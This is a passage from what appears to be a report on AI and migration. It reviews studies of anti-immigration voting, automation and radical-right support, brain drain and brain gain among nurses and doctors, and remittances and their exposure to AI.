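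They also checked whether immigrants had avoided hostile places. A community's votes at the start of a decade did not predict how many immigrants came during that decade. They also predicted each community's arrivals from where earlier immigrants had settled. If a town had 2 percent of the country's Turks and 50,000 more Turks came to Austria, the prediction for that town would be 1,000. The results were similar. The method fails if whatever attracted the first immigrants still affects how people vote.

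Denmark provides a cleaner test. From 1986 to 1998 the government distributed refugees across all 275 municipalities in proportion to their populations. Municipalities had no say in how many they received or when, so the timing was close to random. In *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (2019), Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm found that a one-percentage-point rise in refugees' share of the population between elections increased the vote for anti-immigration parties by 1.34 points in parliamentary elections and 2.32 points in municipal ones. These are large gains for parties that averaged 7.6 and 5.6 percent of the vote. Centre-right parties also gained slightly, and the left lost votes.

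The effect in municipal elections may be larger partly because anti-immigration parties were more likely to run candidates where more refugees had come. The effect in parliamentary elections is still about eight times the Austrian one. The Danish figures cover refugees assigned to municipalities over a few years, whereas the Austrian figure covers all foreign residents, including Germans who had moved to Austria for work.

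In the largest 5 percent of Danish municipalities, refugees either reduced these parties' vote or had no effect on it. Differences in crime, wealth and earlier immigration did not explain the contrast with other municipalities. Surveys provided a partial explanation. People in cities were more likely to have immigrants as friends or colleagues, while people elsewhere more often saw refugees in their neighbourhood without choosing to meet them. If an AI boom draws migrants mainly to large cities, the people who live beside them may object least, but voters in other places will still help decide national policy.

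### Contact and exposure

Huge numbers of refugees passed through some Greek islands in 2015, but residents had almost no chance to get to know them. Between May and September, more than 200,000 asylum seekers passed through Lesvos, which has about 80,000 residents. Nearby Lemnos received none because it lies a few miles farther from the Turkish coast. Greece held elections in January, before most of the refugees arrived, and again on 20 September.

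*Waking Up the Golden Dawn* (Dinas, Matakos and colleagues, 2019) compares how the vote changed on Greek islands with and without refugee arrivals. Before the crisis, support for the neo-fascist party Golden Dawn had moved in parallel on the two sets of islands. In the September 2015 election, its vote share on the islands with arrivals was 2 percentage points, or 44 percent, higher than it would otherwise have been. Support hardly changed among people who were registered to vote on those islands but lived on the mainland, which suggests that seeing the arrivals caused the increase.

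In *Does Exposure to the Refugee Crisis Make Natives More Hostile?*, Hangartner, Dinas and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,070 Greek islanders in early 2017, about a year after refugee arrivals had fallen sharply. Exposure to the arrivals still increased hostility to asylum seekers and immigrants by a quarter of a standard deviation, and hostility to Muslims by a sixth. Exposed islanders were also less willing to donate to the UN's refugee agency and more likely to support keeping asylum seekers' children out of school.

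Most refugees left within a day or two, so they did not compete for jobs, claim benefits or change the islands' culture. Hangartner and colleagues conclude that residents felt threatened by the disorder itself. Rubbish piled up, medical services could not cope, and the mayor of Lesvos asked the government to declare a state of emergency.

In Upper Austria, refugees passed through some towns and stayed for months in others. Steinmayr (2021), in *Contact versus Exposure*, found that the far-right FPÖ gained about 1.5 points more in border towns that refugees crossed on their way to Germany. Housing refugees reduced the party's vote by about 4 points. Towns could refuse to take refugees, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of hosting with that of existing attitudes. Steinmayr instead relied on which towns had large buildings that could house a group, such as homes for students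 or the elderly, which had been built for other reasons long before the crisis.

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, share goals, cooperate and have the authorities' support. Towns that hosted refugees met some of these conditions. In *Did the Refugee Crisis Contribute to the Recent Rise of Far-Right Parties*, Steinmayr (2017) describes how local officials and charities introduced refugees in town newspapers and held welcome events. Refugees made up only about 1.3 percent of the population in these towns.

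Living near refugees does not by itself reduce the anti-immigration vote. Danish municipalities also housed refugees, and the anti-immigration vote rose outside the cities. The fall in Austria may depend on small numbers and organised introductions, which a government would struggle to repeat if arrivals doubled.

### Why national reactions can be larger

Comparisons between towns miss effects that reach the whole country, for example through television news. In Upper Austria, support for the FPÖ stayed near its 2009 level until late 2014, then rose along with asylum claims and newspaper coverage. In September 2015 the party won over 30 percent of the vote, double its previous share. Hosting refugees made this rise smaller in some towns, but the party gained support across the state, including in towns where no refugees lived.

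Halla and colleagues also make a rough national comparison using western European elections between 1970 and 2013. In countries with a far-right party, its vote share was 1.64 points higher when the share of foreign citizens was one point above that country's average. Including countries that never had such a party lowers the figure to 0.53. Both estimates are far above the 0.16 points they found within Austrian communities.

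Part of the difference may be a national reaction that local studies can't detect. But while immigration and far-right voting rose over these decades, heavy industry declined and much else changed too. The national figures are therefore better treated as an upper estimate of immigration's effect.

### Whether opposition eases when entry looks controlled

Politicians often argue that voters will accept immigration if they believe the government controls it. The contrast between the disorder on the Greek islands and the organised welcome in the Austrian hosting towns fits this idea. *The Political Effects of Immigration* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2022), a review of research by economists, also reports that worries about crime centre on irregular immigrants, not immigrants in general.

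But restoring control of the border did not quickly calm people who had seen disorder. Monthly arrivals in Greece fell from a peak of 211,000 to about 3,000 by the end of 2016, but the islanders were still more hostile in 2017. Hungary's government sealed the Croatian border in October 2015, which nearly ended the inflow. *No Country for Asylum Seekers?* reports that settlements on the refugees' route still voted more strongly against refugees in a referendum the following year. The governing party later lost votes there to the far-right opposition, even though it had closed the border.

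Voters can also turn against legal immigration. Most people who came to Britain during the surge of 2022 and 2023 had visas, yet both Conservative and Labour governments responded by tightening the rules. Voters seem to care about how many people arrive as well as whether they arrive in an orderly way.

None of these studies varied how orderly immigration appeared while keeping the number and type of migrants the same. In the Austrian towns, immigration was orderly, but residents could also meet the migrants, and either could explain the lower far-right vote. The evidence that visible disorder increases opposition to immigration is stronger than the evidence that control removes it. If AI leads mainly to more irregular arrivals, it will increase the kind of immigration that voters seem to dislike most.

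### Graduates and less-educated migrants

In the United States, the political effect of immigration depends on migrants' education. *The Political Impact of Immigration* (Mayda, Peri and Steingress, 2022) compared counties between 1990 and 2016 and found that the Republican vote fell where more highly skilled immigrants arrived and rose where more low-skilled immigrants did. This was mainly because existing citizens changed how they voted. The migrants' race and country of origin made no difference.

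According to a summary of an earlier version of the study, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, immigration reduced the Republican vote overall in the average county between 1990 and 2010 because enough of the immigrants were graduates. Low-skilled immigration helped Republicans most in rural counties and where many citizens lacked degrees. Mayda and colleagues think this explains why immigration has helped the right more in Europe, where immigrants have on average been less educated. The Austrian results are consistent with this, since only low- and medium-skilled immigration increased the FPÖ's vote.

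The backlash against AI-driven migration could depend on how robots develop. If robots lag behind office AI and employers recruit mainly carers, cleaners and builders from abroad, they will bring in the workers whose arrival seems to help anti-immigration parties most. If AI raises demand for foreign engineers, the reaction could be mild.

That milder reaction may not last if AI also makes graduate jobs scarce. Citizens have had reasons to welcome skilled immigrants, who tend to pay more in taxes and help create new products, but an unemployed American programmer may care more that a foreign programmer is applying for the same job. In Austria, immigration increased the far-right vote more where immigrants and natives competed for work.

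### Culture or economics

Economists disagree about how much opposition to immigration is economic. Immigrants might lower wages or use public services that natives pay for. Natives may also dislike changes in language, religion or the character of their neighbourhood. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that cultural concerns matter more, although they do not dismiss economic ones.

A study by Card and others used surveys in 21 European countries. Natives' concerns about the people around them, such as those in their neighbourhoods and schools, were two to five times as important to their attitudes to immigration as concerns about wages and taxes. Concerns about the people around them also explained 70 percent of the difference in attitudes between high- and low-skilled natives, compared with 15 percent for economic concerns.

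Survey answers may not reflect how people act, but historical votes give similar results. Tabellini found in earlier research that immigration to American cities in the early twentieth century increased natives' employment. Politicians from these cities still supported limits on immigration, but only when the immigrants came from mainly non-Protestant countries or spoke languages very different from English.

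Until 2003, some Swiss towns held referendums on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Applicants with better jobs and more education succeeded more often, but country of origin was the best predictor of rejection. Applicants from Yugoslavia were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed than those from northern and western Europe.

In other cases, economics seems to explain more. Between 1841 and 1851, over 100,000 Irish immigrants arrived in Boston. Alsan and others found that the anti-immigrant Know Nothing Party did better in Massachusetts towns where immigrants had crowded natives out of jobs. The American county results also fit an economic explanation, because voters' responses depended on immigrants' education rather than their origin. But voters may associate less-educated immigrants with crime or crowded schools as well as with lower wages.

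Another explanation, from Okura's *Red and Blue Immigrants*, is that Americans judge immigrants partly by how they expect them to vote. Americans tend to think of immigrants as future Democrats, which gives Republicans a reason to oppose immigration regardless of its effects on wages or culture.

If voters oppose immigration mainly for economic reasons, their opposition should depend on whether ordinary workers share in an AI boom. If the opposition is mainly cultural, a boom that makes everyone in the destination country richer will not remove it. Alesina and Tabellini also describe how immigration can lead poorer voters to identify more with their nation than with their class. Such voters may support a nationalist party even if its economic policies would leave them worse off.

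### How automation helps anti-immigration parties

Automation can increase support for these parties without any new immigrants. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, gave each person in a survey of western Europeans a score for how exposed they were to industrial robots:

vulnerability = pace of robot adoption × sum over occupations of (chance that the person would once have done the job × how easily machines can do it)

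The chances are based on the jobs that similar people in the same region had before robots spread. If the researchers had used current jobs, a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would have looked unaffected.

People more vulnerable to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right. This held after the researchers accounted for hostility to foreigners, traditional values, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation. In an earlier version, *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries, because a country's own politics or economy might affect how many robots its firms buy. If firms everywhere are buying more robots, the cause is more likely to be better or cheaper robots than one country's politics.

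People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. These feelings could lead them to vote for a radical-right party even if they don't blame immigrants for the effects of automation, and a party that wins their votes can still restrict immigration.

Experiments suggest that learning about automation does not change whom people blame. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that machines threatened more jobs than immigration or trade did. Their views on immigration and trade stayed the same. They did not become more hostile to immigrants, and those who already opposed immigration did not shift their focus to machines.

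These experiments do not contradict the findings on robots, because a few minutes of reading is very different from losing a job. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the decline of trade unions may partly explain why economic distress has helped the right. A laid-off worker in a strong union may hear that the employer is to blame, while one without a union may hear mainly from politicians who blame foreigners.

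### Whether AI will have the same effect as robots

Factory robots mostly threatened manual workers, but AI also threatens office workers, who tend to have more education and different politics. Two recent European studies reach opposite conclusions about how office workers will vote.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and measures exposure to AI by comparing the tasks in each job with what AI patents describe. People in more exposed jobs were more likely to support the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* combines survey data and experiments from western Europe and finds that exposed workers were more likely to support the mainstream right, less likely to support the populist right or the left, and less keen on redistribution.

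The two studies cover different countries and may count different jobs as exposed. Measures of AI exposure also group together people with opposite prospects. A lawyer who uses AI to take on more clients and a clerk whom it replaces may both have high scores. Duris (2025), a student thesis, argues that highly skilled exposed workers will gain from AI, while low-skilled ones will lose and turn against immigration. If so, the average attitude toward immigration among exposed workers could shift in either direction.

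The surveys in the 26-country study date from 2016 to 2022, when few people had lost work to AI. They record how people in certain jobs voted before AI could do much of that work, and workers such as clerks may change their politics after losing their jobs.

In the United States, 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans, according to *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). Democrats are also more likely to work in jobs that AI can affect. Graduates in Democratic cities who lose their jobs may demand higher taxes on AI companies or better unemployment benefits, rather than less immigration.

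Fear of job loss is already common. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Politicians can appeal to this fear whether or not the jobs disappear. They can support immigration restrictions with Karp's argument that AI will make mass immigration unnecessary.

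### Whether the backlash would come first

Voters can react to migration faster than AI is likely to change it. On the Greek islands they responded within months, while the extra migrants in the IMF's high case would arrive over decades. The restrictions of 2024 to 2026 came before AI had visibly increased migration to any of these countries.

If the number of migrants in the United States eventually grew by 2.6 or 17 percent, as the two versions of the choice model implied for that case, their share of the population would rise by about 0.3 or 2.1 percentage points. The table applies the three estimates from Halla and colleagues to these increases.

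| Rise in migrants' share of the US population | Increase in the far-right vote, Austrian communities (0.16 per point) | Western Europe, all countries (0.53) | Western Europe, countries with a far-right party (1.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2.1 points | 0.3 points | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |

These figures are only a guide to scale. European voters can choose a separate far-right party, while most Americans choose between two large ones, and an inflow of mostly graduates might reduce the vote for restricting immigration. Even the largest figure is well below the FPÖ's gain in Upper Austria in 2015, when many people arrived at once and their arrival dominated the news. But 3 points would be enough to decide many American elections.

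If an AI boom made the leading country five times richer, the result could be closer to Europe's 2015 migration crisis. Arrivals might rise quickly enough to dominate the news, and voters could elect a government that stopped most new arrivals within a year or two. Large-scale migration would then be brief unless enforcement failed.

Governments elected on a promise to reduce immigration do not always reduce it. Italy's right-wing government came to power in 2022 with such a promise but has since admitted more foreign workers to fill labour shortages. An ageing country that needs carers may do the same, especially if its government can present their entry as orderly and limited.

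### The supply of AI talent

Governments have little electoral reason to keep AI researchers out. Highly skilled immigration tends to reduce votes for restricting immigration, and researchers are too few to change a country's population noticeably. A government could cut total immigration sharply and still admit all of them.

Recent American restrictions can affect highly skilled workers too. The $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas applies to machine-learning engineers as well as ordinary programmers, and nationality bans can exclude people regardless of skill. A leading laboratory can pay the fee, but a university or a new company may not be able to. Students are also easy to overlook, though many future researchers first arrive as students.

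Less welcoming politics could also discourage people who would get a visa. A researcher with offers from several countries may avoid one where her parents cannot visit or her permit might not be renewed. The share of leading AI researchers working in the United States was already falling before these restrictions, as China's laboratories improved. A backlash would probably speed up that decline, and could shrink the American lead in AI that was expected to attract migrants.

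### Changing policy or weakening democracy

A government that limits immigration after winning an election on that promise is doing what voters asked. Democracy weakens when a government interferes with courts, elections or the press, or when many citizens stop accepting the results of votes. Studies of how immigration affects voting do not measure these changes, so a rise in the far-right vote is not by itself evidence of democratic decline.

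Austria mostly had the milder outcome. The FPÖ joined a coalition government in 2000, and in 2002 the coalition passed stricter immigration laws, including requirements that immigrants study German. The party lost heavily in an election that year after internal conflicts. In Denmark, the arrival of refugees moved votes to the right, and mainstream centre-right parties won some of those votes.

Greece's institutions faced a harder test. Golden Dawn became the third-largest party in parliament in 2015, which gave it the right to appoint a deputy speaker. It lost all its seats in 2019, and the next year a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. The institutions survived, but the party had never governed, and a movement with similar aims and a parliamentary majority could do far more damage.

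AI may weaken trust in democracy more directly than migration does. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which people expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions after reading that AI replaces jobs. The researchers think governments can counter this by explaining that people can still influence how AI develops. Trust was measured just after the reading and may soon recover, but people who keep hearing about layoffs would get the same message many times.

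Helping workers who lose their jobs might reduce the anger that radical parties benefit from, and AI could provide the money. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so in principle their profits could pay for redistribution. Getting voters to agree may be harder. Alesina and Tabellini find that immigration usually reduces natives' support for redistribution, especially when immigrants come from culturally distant countries. A country that gained greatly from AI and admitted many migrants could therefore afford to compensate its workers but lack enough voter support to do so.

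## What sending countries lose and gain

If rich countries close their borders, the evidence suggests that many poor countries would end up worse off, even though they would keep the doctors and engineers they paid to train. The chance of emigrating leads more people to train, and those who leave send money home. AI could shrink both gains if rich countries stop admitting these workers or no longer need them.

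### Brain drain and brain gain

*Brain drain* is the loss of educated people to other countries. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a research review by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), reports that 18 percent of bachelor's degree holders from low-income countries live in OECD countries. A third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated.

*Brain gain* happens when the chance to emigrate leaves a country with more educated people than it would otherwise have. Suppose a nurse earns $4,000 a year at home and $52,000 abroad, and one nurse in twenty gets a visa. A student who is deciding what to study can expect, on average:

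expected pay = (0.05 × 52,000) + (0.95 × 4,000) = $6,400

That is 60 percent more than nursing pays at home, so more students choose it, and 19 out of 20 of them stay.

A country gains nurses only if the extra students who train outnumber the nurses who leave. If 5 percent of nurses emigrate, the country needs to train about 5 percent more to have as many as before. If a third emigrate, it needs to train 50 percent more, and if nine in ten emigrate, it needs to train ten times as many. Brain gain is therefore much easier to achieve when most trained people stay.

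### Philippine nurses and American visas

The Philippines sends more nurses abroad than any other country. In 2000 and 2005 the United States released a total of about 180,000 work visas, open to nurses, that had gone unused in earlier years. The number of Filipino nurses moving there rose from about 1,200 in 1999 to 7,300 in 2006. The extra visas ran out in February 2007, and the number soon fell to about 2,000 a year.

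Enrolment in nursing degrees in the Philippines rose from 90,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2006, even though a former health secretary warned in 2003 that the country would be "bled dry of nurses".

Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, tested whether the visas caused this. They compared provinces that had sent many nurses to the United States in 1990 with provinces that had sent few. New visas should matter more in the first group, where more people know a nurse who has moved. Nursing enrolment followed similar trends in both groups until 2000, then grew much faster in the first group. For each additional nurse who left for the United States, about nine more people qualified as nurses in the Philippines.

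The national totals give a lower ratio, about four newly qualified nurses for each one who left. Batista and colleagues count 26,835 nurses who left for the United States between 2000 and 2006 and 113,775 people who qualified. But a nursing degree takes four years, so these totals miss the largest classes, which graduated after 2006.

The extra nursing candidates were less well prepared. Only 38 percent of them passed the licensing exam, compared with 58 percent of candidates before the visas expanded. Most of the new students seem to have switched from other subjects, so other professions may have lost recruits. However, more of them finished their degrees, and the total number of graduates rose by about 12 percent.

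Training could expand this quickly because many private colleges added nursing courses. Enrolment barely rose where few colleges could do so. Abarcar and Theoharides warn that countries with less higher education, including many in sub-Saharan Africa, may not be able to respond the same way.

### What happened when the visas ran out

The increase in training lasted only while students thought they had a good chance of a visa. Enrolment fell after 2007, and by 2013 the extra enrolment in the provinces that sent many nurses had disappeared.

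Most students already enrolled in nursing courses finished them. About 113,000 people graduated in nursing in 2009, ten times as many as in 2002, but by then the United States was admitting fewer than two Filipino nurses for every hundred graduates. A government programme hired 20,000 nurses, who worked partly in rural areas. Others paid hospitals to let them work as "volunteers", and some took jobs in call centres.

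AI could put students in other fields in the same position. Someone who starts a four-year computing degree today has to guess whether foreign employers will still want programmers when she graduates. The table shows how expected pay in the earlier example changes if people lose the chance to work abroad or if AI lowers the value of their skills.

| Situation | Expected pay, dollars a year |
|---|---|
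| One in twenty gets a job abroad at $52,000 | 6,400 |
| Rich countries halve the number of visas | 5,200 |
| AI halves pay abroad | 5,100 |
| Nobody gets a job abroad | 4,000 |
| Nobody gets a job abroad, and AI halves pay at home | 2,000 |

Closing a border to migrants removes the chance to emigrate as a reason to train, but the skill remains as useful at home as before. If AI takes over the work, the skill may lose its value everywhere, and students would then have less reason to learn it than if nobody had ever emigrated.

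If robots improve more slowly than office AI, demand for migrants could also shift from graduates to manual workers. A teenager who can earn good money on a foreign building site has less reason to finish school. *Selective Migration and Economic Development* (Cha'Ngom, Deuster and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies, including one in Mexico, in which more opportunities for low-skilled migrants reduced education. But education can rise once migrants' earnings reach home. Low-skilled migration from Malawi to South Africa raised education in the migrants' home areas in the long run, according to research that Batista and colleagues review.

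### Doctors in Nigeria

A country can train more health workers than it loses and still have patients who never see a doctor. In *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky*, Okeke (2021) measured the effect of adding a doctor to health centres in rural Nigeria. Working with the government, he randomly assigned some communities a new doctor for about a year, others an extra mid-level worker, such as a nurse or midwife, and the rest no additional staff.

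Deaths in the first week of life fell by about 20 percent where a doctor arrived, but an extra mid-level worker made no measurable difference. The fall was larger when the doctor had been there for more of the pregnancy, as we would expect if the doctors caused it. According to the American Economic Association's *Improving local health care in developing countries* (2023), a summary of the published study, the reduction was large enough to close the gap in newborn deaths between rural and urban Nigeria.

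Clemens argues that the experiment placed doctors in villages and did not stop anyone from leaving the country, so it does not show that newborns die whenever a Nigerian doctor emigrates. A doctor who could not emigrate might open a practice in Lagos, which would not help a village in the north. Batista and colleagues report that, across 53 African countries, higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home, and there was no sign that it worsened infant mortality. They recommend paying doctors to work in rural areas rather than restricting emigration.

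The experiment is good evidence of how much a village gains from a doctor, but not of why the village had none. In 2016 Nigeria had one doctor for every 2,500 people, compared with about one for every 370 in the United States. Doctors are so scarce in Nigeria that some of those who left would probably have treated people who now go without care. Higher rural pay would help, but it would also draw some doctors away from the cities unless the total number grew.

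Other graduates are less scarce. Clemens reports that 55 percent of university-educated workers under 25 in Mali, and 30 percent in Uganda, can find only part-time work or none. If one of them emigrates, the country loses little current output.

### The 6.7 percent estimate

Clemens cites an estimate that income per person in low-income countries is 6.7 percent higher than it would be without emigration. The estimate comes from later versions of the study by Cha’Ngom and colleagues, who modeled 174 countries using 2010 data. They calculated what each country's income would be if none of its people had moved to the OECD.

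In this imagined world without emigration, fewer people get an education, because they can't use it abroad. Families receive no remittances, and firms have fewer foreign contacts to trade with and learn from. But the country has more customers and taxpayers, and it keeps the graduates who would have left. In the 2023 version, the losses outweigh the benefits in most countries. Emigration raises the income of people who stay in low- and lower-middle-income countries by 2.7 to 6.1 percent, depending on the assumptions.

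Individual countries differ widely from the average. Under the more favourable assumptions, 156 countries gain and 18 lose. Jamaica gains 43 percent and Haiti 35 percent, while Grenada loses 11 percent and Suriname 14 percent. The countries that lose are mostly small, and in some of them too large a share of the educated population has left.

Nobody can observe a world without emigration, so the result depends heavily on how strongly people are assumed to respond to the chance of working abroad. In an earlier model with a weaker assumed response, countries outside the OECD gained only 0.3 percent. If AI led students to stop expecting jobs abroad, the true gain could fall towards that estimate, even while existing migrants kept sending money home.

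A sudden closure would also differ from the model's world, where nobody has ever left. A country would keep the training colleges and foreign contacts that past emigration had helped to build, at least for a time. In the first few years it might have more skilled workers than before, because students already in training would graduate and stay.

### Whether AI specialists are like nurses

There is some evidence of brain gain in computing as well as nursing. When the United States raised the limit on H-1B visas, more Indian students and workers learned computer science, according to research that Batista and colleagues describe. A 10 percent rise in Indians' earnings in the United States increased IT employment in India by 5.8 percent. Workers whose visas expired took their experience home, which helped India's outsourcing industry grow.

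Ordinary AI engineers may follow this pattern, since a computing degree teaches much of what they need. Leading researchers are different because few people can do their work, and a college can't produce more of them just by adding a course. Many of the most able Indian students leave. Of the 100 highest scorers on the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering schools, 62 percent have moved abroad.

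An AI researcher needs data and a great deal of computing power, most of which is in the United States, while a nurse can be useful in almost any hospital. A poor country may therefore lose less than it seems to when a researcher leaves, because she could not have done the same work there. But the country still loses the other work she could have done there, such as teaching students or starting a company. In Italy, higher emigration of skilled young people after a recession reduced the number of new firms.

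Emigrants can also help their home countries, whether they stay abroad or return. After rules on mobility changed in Europe, each 1 percent increase in emigration from a country raised patent applications there by 0.64 percent over the next two years. When African scientists trained in the United States returned home, their colleagues published 12 percent more. AI researchers may pass on less than these scientists and inventors did, because the leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret.

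For nurses, the main threat to brain gain is a change in visa rules, since robots are still bad at physical care. Programmers face that threat too, along with AI that can already do much of their work. Some skilled migrants surveyed in Europe gave AI jobs or training as a reason for moving, but a country can't base its education policy on that demand if it may change before students graduate.

### The money migrants send home

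*Remittances* are money that migrants send home, usually to their families. In December 2024 the World Bank estimated that low- and middle-income countries would receive $685 billion that year. The bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gives a lower figure for 2024, $653 billion, out of $856 billion worldwide. The United Nations (2026) also uses the lower figure, "over US$650 billion". By the December estimate, India received the most, about $129 billion, followed by Mexico with $68 billion.

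UN DESA's *Monthly Briefing on the World Economic Situation and Prospects* (2025) reports that remittances to developing countries exceeded foreign direct investment and aid combined in both 2023 and 2024. They continued to rise in most developing regions in 2025.

Families spend much of the money migrants send home on daily expenses, but some of it pays for school, medical care or a small business. Batista and colleagues describe a study in the Philippines that used changes in exchange rates to measure the long-run effects. Migrants from different provinces work in different countries, so when a foreign currency rises against the peso, some provinces receive more money than others. Provinces that gained this way later had higher incomes and better-educated people, who went on to get higher-skilled jobs abroad.

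If an AI boom raises migrants' wages, their home countries could benefit even if nobody else is allowed to leave. If AI takes migrants' jobs, those countries could lose. When the 2008–09 recession hit Mexicans working in the United States, their home communities temporarily spent less on education.

Remittances continue after a border closes because migrants already abroad keep earning. Latin America and the Caribbean received a record $173.7 billion in 2025, up 7.3 percent from 2024, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (2026), even though the United States had tightened its immigration rules. Mexico was the main exception. The bank attributes the 2025 growth to exceptional conditions that are now easing, and some migrants who feared deportation may have been sending their savings home. If few new migrants arrive for many years, remittances will probably decline as those already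 abroad retire or bring their families to join them.

### AI exposure through remittances

A country where AI can do little of the work may still depend on wages earned in a country where it can do much more. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the work in each country AI could do or speed up. It averages estimates for individual occupations, weighted by how many people in the country have each job. The scores run from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a large finance industry.

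They then took into account the exposure of the countries that remittances come from. Exposure scores rose for 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 percent of GDP. Tajikistan's score rose from 0.222 to 0.300. It received remittances equal to 47.9 percent of its GDP in 2024, and most of the money comes from Russia, which has a score of 0.298.

The new score of 0.300 probably overstates how much of Tajikistan's income depends on jobs that AI can affect. We would expect that score if we looked only at the countries where the migrants work. If remittances were weighted at 47.9 percent and work at home at 52.1 percent, the combined score would be about 0.26.

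The measure also assumes that migrants do the same mix of jobs as everyone else in the destination country. But many Tajiks in Russia work in construction, where today's AI can do much less than it can in a bank. So do many Central Americans in the United States, who send home money worth about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador. Their remittances are more vulnerable to a construction slump or deportation than to AI that does office work, though better robots would change that.

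Murugan and colleagues stress that workers exposed to AI do not necessarily lose from it. AI may make a worker more productive and raise her pay, which would let her send more money home.

The amounts at stake are still large. If Tajikistan's remittances fell by 10 percent, the country would lose income worth 4.8 percent of its GDP. In the high case of the IMF's model, AI adds only 2.7 percent to the output of low-income countries over ten years. A 10 percent rise in remittances would add as much as the fall would take away, so AI's effect on migrants' wages could matter more to Tajikistan than its effect on work at home.

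*Automation, Migration, and Development* (Bhattarai and Adhikari, 2026) argues that automation in rich countries reduces demand for migrant workers, which leaves South Asia and North Africa with lower remittances and more unemployed young people. That is plausible if robots take over construction and cleaning, but earlier waves of automation in the United States mostly moved migrants into other jobs.

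### When fewer people leave

Some people who would have emigrated compete for jobs at home instead. The Upjohn Institute's *How changes in migration to the U.S. affect Mexico’s labor market* summarises a study of this effect by Gonzalo Ares de Parga-Regalado and Marta Prato. They compared local job markets in Mexico as emigration changed, using the identity cards that Mexican consulates issue to citizens in the United States. The cards record where each person came from.

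When the share of people emigrating from an area fell by one percentage point, total employment hardly changed. But the share of workers in formal jobs, which employers report to the tax authorities and labour law protects, rose by 1.45 percentage points. Wages in formal private jobs fell by 3.8 percent. The people who stayed instead of emigrating seem to have been able to get formal jobs, and the competition lowered pay for others in those jobs.

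Employers gain, at least for a while, when fewer people leave, because skilled staff should be easier to find. When educated workers left the new EU members in Eastern Europe for the west, labour costs at home rose by 7 percent and productivity fell by 6 percent, according to Batista and colleagues. Both effects faded as firms adjusted. Some people who cannot leave may also start firms of their own.

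Families that relied on a foreign job are more likely to lose. Japan once admitted many Filipino women as entertainers, a fairly well-paid job, and then closed this route. Average household income fell by 0.5 percent more, and child labour rose by 2.8 percent more, in provinces that depended heavily on these jobs than in provinces that depended on them little. The average income loss is small because it includes the many households with nobody in Japan.

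The effect of a general closure to migrants would depend on whether the home economy could create enough jobs. Because Mexico's workforce is ageing, the country may absorb people who stay more easily than an African country where the number of young adults is growing fast. If AI also reduced outsourcing work, educated people could lose both their best jobs at home and their chance of leaving.

### Emigration and political reform

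Emigration can weaken political reform by removing the people most likely to demand it. A journalist or union organiser who moves to London is less able to vote or protest at home. A government may be glad to see its critics go, especially if they send home money that makes life easier for their families.

But emigrants can also spread political ideas. Batista and colleagues describe an experiment with immigrants in Portugal from Cape Verde, a small West African country. Researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, a programme to help them integrate. Election participation was 12 percent higher among their closest contacts in Cape Verde than among those of migrants who were not offered the programme. Support for men and women sharing household decisions was also 4 to 6 percent higher.

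Because chance decided who was offered help, this is good evidence that migrants can influence people at home. It is weaker evidence that they can change a government, since Cape Verde was already a democracy. Countries that send more students to universities in well-functioning democracies tend to become more democratic later. This doesn't show that studying abroad is the cause, since a government that is becoming more open may also let more students go abroad.

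The views migrants pass on to people at home depend on where they have lived. Jordanians who returned from more conservative Arab countries brought back more conservative views about the role of women. If AI made the Gulf states or China the main destinations instead of Western democracies, emigration might do less to encourage democratic reform, and could even discourage it.

If the democracies that lead in AI stop admitting people, fewer migrants and students will bring democratic habits home. More people who are unhappy with their government will also have to stay. They may demand reform, but unemployment could also lead to violent unrest or to support for an authoritarian leader. Bhattarai and Adhikari expect falling demand for migrant workers to contribute to unrest among young people, who can organise through social media. Whether such protests improve a government will depend partly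 on how it responds, and AI surveillance may help it repress them.

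## If income comes from transfers and ownership instead of wages

Most migration research assumes that people move to earn higher wages. If AI comes to do most work, as in the scenario where one country far outgrows the rest, wages could fall close to zero. People in the leading country would then live mainly on shares in companies or payments from the state. Moving there could still make a poor person much richer, but only if the country gave her part of that income. Its residents would also gain less from admitting her than they do now.

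### What people would move for

The place premium depends on someone hiring the migrant. A Nigerian who earns eight times as much in the United States does so because an American employer wants her work. If a robot does the job instead, moving may not raise her wage, however rich Americans have become.

People would still have reasons to move to a rich country, which can offer good hospitals and schools, cash payments, safety, and a legal status that lets a family stay. But the people who gain most from moving would change. Today, a healthy 25-year-old can earn far more abroad than her grandmother can. If a country paid every resident the same amount, her grandmother would gain as much as she would, and a family of five would gain five times as much as one person. Governments that choose migrants for their skills would have little reason to keep doing so.

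Only some countries could afford such payments. Yelizarova's essay *The Missing Institution* points out that governments now rely heavily on taxing workers' incomes. They would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Countries with AI companies or data centres could tax those instead, while countries that depend on cheap labour or remittances might have little left to tax.

### The citizenship premium

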